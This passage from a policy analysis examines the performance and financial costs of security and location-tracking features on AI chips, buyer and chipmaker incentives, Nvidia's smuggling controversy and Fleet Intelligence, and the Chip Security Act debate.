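This tolerance is lower when a weapon has to carry its own power supply. The National Academies consider lower energy use critical for putting more intelligence into munitions and for piloting drones. Suppose a small drone uses 200 watts, 20 of them for its processor. If a protected processor needs 25 watts to do the same work, the drone's total rises to 205 watts and its flight time falls by about 2.4%. That may be acceptable, but the extra heat and the weight of a tamper-resistant enclosure could make the part unusable in a small missile, however much the program is willing to pay.

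The department is trying to get newer chips for these uses. In 2023 one of its programs gave Boeing and Northrop Grumman access to Intel's upcoming 18A process to develop test chips. So performance does matter in defense. A weapon usually has a minimum performance requirement. Overhead is generally acceptable if the chip still meets that requirement, but overhead that pushes the chip below it can rule the chip out.

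### What a 5% slowdown costs a data center

For AI companies, by contrast, more speed is always useful. They can use any extra computing power to train a larger model or serve more customers, so every percent of performance lost reduces how much they can do.

If a security feature slows every chip in a 100,000-chip cluster by 5%, the owner loses the work of 5,000 full-speed chips. At Epoch's prices, 5,000 chips cost $185 million for B200s or $215 million for B300s. Replacing the lost work would take 5,263 chips, because the new ones would also be 5% slower.

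The chips are only part of the cost. Epoch AI cites estimates of $44,000 to $49,000 per chip for complete server racks with Nvidia's GB200, which pairs the B200 with an ordinary processor. At that price, racks with 5,000 chips would cost $220 million to $245 million, excluding the building. They would also need about 12 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads, so an owner whose site already uses all the power it can get could not run them there. Chips can also be hard to buy, since Epoch AI reports that most major AI companies want more than they can get.

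A 5% loss of performance looks smaller when measured in time. A 90-day training run would take nearly 95 days. Epoch finds that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, so the loss sets an owner back by a little over two months of normal progress. A company in a close race might find that delay intolerable, while a university laboratory would probably accept it.

Gartner's forecast implies that AI data centers will account for about $584 billion of chip revenue in 2026. A security feature that reduced these chips' performance by 5%, a loss that a radar designer would consider negligible, could waste about $29 billion. That is more than the highest estimate for the entire military and aerospace chip market in 2023.

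### Security on the computing path

The 5% in this example is an assumption. The real loss from a feature such as confidential computing depends on what the chip is doing, because the encryption mostly slows data entering or leaving the chip. Calculations on data already inside the chip can run at close to normal speed.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a job spends a fraction *t* of its time moving data, and encryption makes those transfers take *k* times as long. If the chip can't calculate while it waits, the job takes

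1 − *t* + *kt*

times as long as before. When transfers take 2% of the time and encryption doubles them, the whole job takes 2% longer. When they take 20%, it takes 20% longer, even though the encryption is exactly the same.

A single chip that answers questions with a model stored in its own memory loses relatively little performance to encryption, because the questions and answers are tiny compared with the model. A job that keeps loading new data from the rest of the computer will lose more. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must also constantly send results to each other. The loss from encrypting that traffic may be very small if each link has circuits that can encrypt at full speed, but it could be large if the data must pass through another processor, as in flexHEG, though nobody has published a measurement. A test on one chip therefore can't show how a cluster would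 perform, and a result for an older chip may not apply to a newer one with faster links or better encryption circuits.

Off-switch circuits inside the chip take up area as well as time. Making room for them on an H100 might mean removing about 0.5% of its arithmetic circuits, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 500 chips' worth of work. The loss would be larger if the security circuits also forced the chip to run at a lower clock speed, which can't be determined from the area figure. A meter that only counts operations should be less of a problem, because the calculation doesn't have to wait for it.

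### Checks that act rarely

Location checks take very little of a chip's time. If the main processor stops for 10 milliseconds every hour to sign a reply, 100,000 chips together lose about a quarter of one chip's work. If a separate security processor signs the reply, the main processor doesn't need to stop.

Tee and Happel's fingerprint check takes longer, about 5.8 seconds for two runs. Done once a day, it uses 0.007% of each chip's time, equivalent to the work of seven chips in a cluster of 100,000. The loss is this small only if all the chips stop together. In a training run where every chip waits for the slowest, 100,000 separate pauses of 5.8 seconds would add 6.7 days of waiting to every day of work, and the run would never finish. The operator would have to run all the checks at the same time, perhaps while the software is saving its progress anyway.

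An operating license can slow a chip both when the license is renewed and during calculations. The chip verifies a new license only once every few days, which takes almost no time, but the circuits that enforce it may act on every calculation. If the regulator makes renewals less frequent, any slowdown from those circuits stays the same.

These differences give a regulator a reason to prefer rare checks and human inspectors wherever they are good enough. If chips last four years, a 5% slowdown on 100,000 B200s costs about $46 million a year. At an assumed $200,000 per inspector, the same money would pay for 230 inspectors, far more than a single cluster would need. If an owner refuses to let inspectors in, the regulator may have to accept a slower chip.

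## Who pays for security and who gains from it

A slower or more closely watched chip costs its owner money under either threat model. In defense, the owner who pays for assurance also gets the benefit. In AI compute governance, the owner would pay much of the cost of a mechanism that restricts him, while most of the benefit would go to others.

Suppose an armed force is buying chips for a radar. Assurance would cost $2 million and cut the chance of successful sabotage from 1% to 0.2%. Sabotage would cost the force $500 million, so assurance would save it $4 million on average, a net gain of $2 million. Now suppose a data center company is buying AI chips, and a governance mechanism would cost it the same $2 million in lost computing time and paperwork. The mechanism would also prevent $4 million of expected harm, but to people outside the company.

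| Case | Buyer's result if it accepts | Buyer's result if it refuses | Other people's gain if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense assurance | +$2 million | 0 | 0 |
| Governance mechanism, no rule or reward | −$2 million | 0 | +$4 million |
| Governance mechanism, expected fine of $5 million for refusing | −$2 million | −$5 million | +$4 million |
| Governance mechanism as the condition for buying chips that would earn the company $10 million | +$8 million | 0 | +$4 million |

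The armed force will buy the assurance. Without a rule or a reward, the data center company will reject the mechanism, even though everyone together would be $2 million better off with it. A chipmaker that built it in anyway could lose customers to one that didn't. Either a fine or access to the chips would change the company's choice.

Access works as a reward only if the company can't buy equally good chips elsewhere without the mechanism. If it could, refusing would earn it the full $10 million. Some owners want others to believe them, as in the case of two rival countries. If proof of good behavior were worth $3 million to the company, it would buy the mechanism without any pressure.

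### Defense as a customer

The Pentagon benefits from chip security, but the National Academies found in 2024 that commercial chip companies have little reason to seek its business, since its orders are small and come with contracting rules that other customers don't impose. Small orders also make each custom chip more expensive, because much of the cost comes before the first one ships. If design checks and masks cost $20 million, they add $20,000 to each chip in an order of 1,000, but only $20 in an order of a million.

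In September 2023 the department awarded GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract for securely made chips. The department may spend up to $3.1 billion under the contract but doesn't have to, and the initial funding was $17.3 million, about 0.6% of that limit. Even the full amount would average $310 million a year. Gartner's forecast for AI data-center chips in 2026 works out to almost 1,900 times as much.

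Incentives can be weak inside the department too. A program manager pays for assurance out of a limited budget, and if it works, nothing happens. Sabotage might not come to light for ten years, when somebody else is running the program. The armed force gains the $4 million in the example, but the person who decides whether to spend the $2 million may never see that benefit.

Assurance is cheapest when it uses something the supplier already wants, such as the factory records in the trial that Coleman's panel reviewed. More money or better use of commercial records could therefore solve much of the defense problem, but neither would give the owner of an AI chip a reason to accept restrictions.

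### Who profits from a smuggled chip

A chipmaker's interests differ from both the regulator's and the owner's. By the time a smuggler takes a server to China, the maker has usually sold the chips inside it at the normal price. The maker loses nothing from the diversion unless somebody punishes it, whereas a stricter check might have prevented the sale.

A chipmaker's reported Chinese revenue doesn't show how much it earns from chips that reach China through front companies. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero, according to a Reuters article in The Standard. But if a front company buys chips in Malaysia, the maker records the sale as Malaysian.

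Nvidia's spending is consistent with weak incentives. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation, reports that about three dozen of the company's 42,000 employees worked on global trade compliance, and that since 2022 Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept inspections. But GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell, often carry out the inspections for Nvidia and for Super Micro, which sells servers containing Nvidia's chips.

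Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the company's side to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, after closed sessions with House committees earlier that week. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia had complied with export law and had never knowingly diverted anything. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a complicated supply chain and said the chips went astray through "our customers' customers' customer". His account reasonably explains why a maker can't follow a chip through paperwork alone, and it is a good argument for a check that stays with the chip.

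Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was less forgiving. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, he said the company probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that diversion was insignificant compared with the capacity China already had, according to Infobae. But even the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, equivalent to 290,000 H100s, seems significant next to the 3.5 million AI chips that Chinese suppliers may deliver in 2026, although the chips differ in power.

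The smuggler's incentive is much easier to measure. A server rack with Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally, and one reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in autumn 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. That leaves $2.2 million to cover the smuggler's expenses and profit. If the authorities catch one smuggler in ten, the penalty has to exceed $22 million per rack to make smuggling unprofitable on average. If a location check raises the chance of being caught to one in two, a penalty of $4.4 million is enough. A shell company without assets won't pay either penalty, so the authorities also have to find the people behind it. The location check also doesn't reduce what a Chinese buyer will pay, because the rack still works in China.

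Paying informants could also raise the chance of detection. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A $22 million fine would earn the whistleblower at least $2.2 million, as much as the smuggler's margin on a rack.

### Reasons to build the features anyway

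Some buyers want to track their chips for their own protection. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes the purpose as protection against theft and other security breaches. Google designs and owns the chips and would bear the loss from a theft, so it can justify the cost of tracking in the same way as the armed force in the example.

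Makers may also want to sell similar products to different customers at different prices. This fails if customers who pay less can resell to those who would pay more. Intel On Demand and Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining both used technical restrictions to separate customers in this way. A maker could similarly use a location check to detect that chips it sold at a discount in one country had moved to another. The maker gains from this at the owner's expense, so owners would have little reason to want it.

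Looser export limits could be worth much more to a company like Nvidia than a security feature costs. Suppose the feature costs $50 million to develop and lets a maker sell 10,000 more chips at a profit of $15,000 each. The maker would earn $150 million from those sales, or $100 million after paying for the feature. The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) made this argument explicitly in its original text, predicting "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners.

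However, the maker has to spend the $50 million first and trust the government to open the market later. In 2024, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department address this with advance market commitments, in which a government promises a market for a product before anyone has built it. Such a commitment would do little unless it survived changes of administration, and US policy on selling Nvidia's H20 to China reversed twice in 2025.

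Companies acting in their own interest also tend to build weaker protection than a regulator needs. A check that helps a cloud company find stolen servers only has to withstand a thief, while a regulator may need one that the cloud company itself can't defeat. A chipmaker that already offers the basic feature has little to gain by spending more to protect that feature from its own customers, so this extra protection is the most likely to need public money or a rule.

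### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia started with private motives. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reports that the optional location software Nvidia had in December 2025 was mainly meant to monitor the performance of large groups of chips. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence.

An open-source program on each server reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program cannot change how the chips work. On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the system can also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Operators can see each machine's temperature, power use and faults, and find idle machines. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático*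 (2026) reports that the service is free for owners of data-center chips and for customers who rent them. An honest company can therefore benefit from running the software, which also supplies the location data.

That wasn't enough to get everyone to install it. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. This is close to the last row of the payoff table, except that Nvidia offers the reward instead of a government. The reward works because AI chips are scarce, and preferred access would be worth much less if supply caught up with demand.

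Nvidia then announced its wider requirement for foreign neoclouds on November 30, a day before Huang's first session with the House committees, and created a chief compliance officer position reporting to both Huang and the board, according to CBS News. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) quotes Huang telling the Senate that Fleet Intelligence would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", though two months earlier the company had declined to say whether it could.

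In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that its chips couldn't be located, according to former staffers who spoke to Semafor. *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), published on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, relays the story and adds that Nvidia said locating chips would take entirely new technology and would still be easy to spoof. That contradicts the private assurance that Representative Foster described to MIT Technology Review. The accounts may describe different things, since estimating which country a cooperative customer's chip is in is much easier than locating a chip whose owner is cheating. But the basic software existed for almost a year before Nvidia required anyone to use it, which suggests that political pressure mattered more than engineering.

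The new requirement may still be weak. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for ignoring it, according to TechRadar, and TecnoAndroid found no deadline. The 100,000 processors the system covers are about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Nvidia would also be enforcing the rule against its own customers, and its record is poor. The company says it had stopped doing business with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected smuggling, by summer 2025. The Business Times cites shipping records showing that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over the following eight months. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the US Justice Department is still investigating. Whatever the department finds, the shipments suggest that a chipmaker's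 refusal to sell to a buyer may not keep its chips from that buyer.

### The Chip Security Act

A law could make tracking compulsory for every American chipmaker, so that none could win customers by leaving it out. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS explains that the original version would have required location checks within 180 days. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that tracking might be infeasible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, as The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* records.

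In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a version for the annual defense bill that was easier on the industry in several ways. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the final rule. The text kept site audits and certification as alternatives to timing checks, and the requirements could vary by region and customer. The rule wouldn't apply to chips in the United States or to foundries that make other companies' designs. The department couldn't use the Act to require a location check that needed physical changes to the hardware.

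That last exemption saves makers a lot of money, but with it the first phase would do little to produce chips that resist their owners. The department would still study stronger protections, as in the early version. Before requiring any, it would have to estimate their effect on performance, the weaknesses they might introduce and the cost of defeating them on a large scale.

Huizenga's text also offers vague rewards. The department would develop incentives for companies to adopt the mechanisms and recommend ways to relax export controls for chips that have them. A recommendation alone wouldn't let a chipmaker sell to new markets, so the company still couldn't count on the extra $150 million in the earlier example.

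By November the Senate's version of the defense bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports to China. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed, gave it on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland reports that the three bills changed very little during negotiations. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the defense bill, which it has passed every year for half a century.

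### What compliance would cost

The most official estimate covers only a small part of the cost. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each. That comes to $12 million from 2026 to 2031, less than the margin on smuggling six B300 racks. The staff would write rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but the estimate doesn't list inspecting data centers abroad among their tasks.

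The office also expected private companies' costs to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a burden on business as large. But it counted only the cost of answering requests for information, and only for companies that don't need an export license. That law doesn't treat export license conditions as a burden on business, so the estimate leaves out what Nvidia would spend on the security mechanisms themselves, which is probably the largest direct expense.

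In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that timing checks were the cheapest of the bill's main options, according to Infobae's account of the MIT Technology Review article. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* states the finding more strongly, calling timing checks "most effective and economical". Avellar and Grunewald also consider timing checks relatively cheap because the checks use attestation features the chips already have.

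IAPS estimated that a full system would need 100 to 500 new servers. If each costs $20,000 a year to run, the total is roughly $2 million to $10 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, that is $2 to $10 per chip each year, compared with a price of about $37,000 for a B200.

Lost sales could cost a chipmaker far more than the servers. If tracking drove away 1% of $50 billion in foreign sales, the company would lose $500 million in revenue. The most important number in the debate is how many buyers would leave, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

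### The arguments over a mandate

Sponsors of the Act argue that an export license is only as effective as the checks that follow the sale. Cases now before the courts support this argument. American prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted about $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025 and used dummy servers to fool inspectors. According to GZERO Media, the smugglers also used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. If these allegations are true, an inspector who counts boxes can miss the fraud completely. A check that requires each chip to sign a message with its secret key could detect empty dummies, because they don't have the key.

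Supporters accept that determined owners may defeat software checks. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the checks are still a cheap deterrent, especially against large data centers, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* similarly argues that security doesn't have to be perfect. The deterrence argument is persuasive for the commercial smugglers in recent cases, who want to make money and avoid prison, but much less so for a state that can afford a laboratory.

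Companies that sell tracking services also support the bill, as Perlo reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026). In *The Chip Security Act* (2026), the location-verification company GeoComply urged Congress to pass the bill. These companies know the technology, but they would gain customers from the mandate, just as chipmakers might lose some.

Critics have two main arguments. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that required location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Any program that reports to an outside server adds some risk, and a flaw in a compulsory one would affect many owners at once. But Nvidia can less easily make this argument now that it requires such a program itself. Under Huizenga's text, a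 company that considered the software too risky could also ask to use site audits.

The other argument is about trust, and it applies even if the software works perfectly. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify chip locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look as if Washington controls it. China's treatment of the H20 shows that a government can act on this suspicion without technical evidence.

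The Act's supporters reply that it rules out the features buyers fear most. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text is weaker, providing only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. It also leaves the department's other export powers intact, so a foreign buyer who wanted a firm guarantee would need a ban.

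The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* presents tracking as a basis for "trusted trade", in which partner countries accept checks and get easier access to chips. This exchange is the best answer to the argument about trust because it gives the foreign owner something in return, but it depends on the United States relaxing its controls. If partners get the tracking but no extra chips, they are in the second row of the payoff table.

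They could then look for other suppliers. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would compare foreign chips with American ones every year. It could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers couldn't deal with the supply of foreign chips outside the scheme. Tom's Hardware puts demand for AI chips in China at well over 5 million in 2026. That is more than China's suppliers can deliver, so they probably have few to spare for export. American makers can impose unpopular conditions as long as that shortage lasts.
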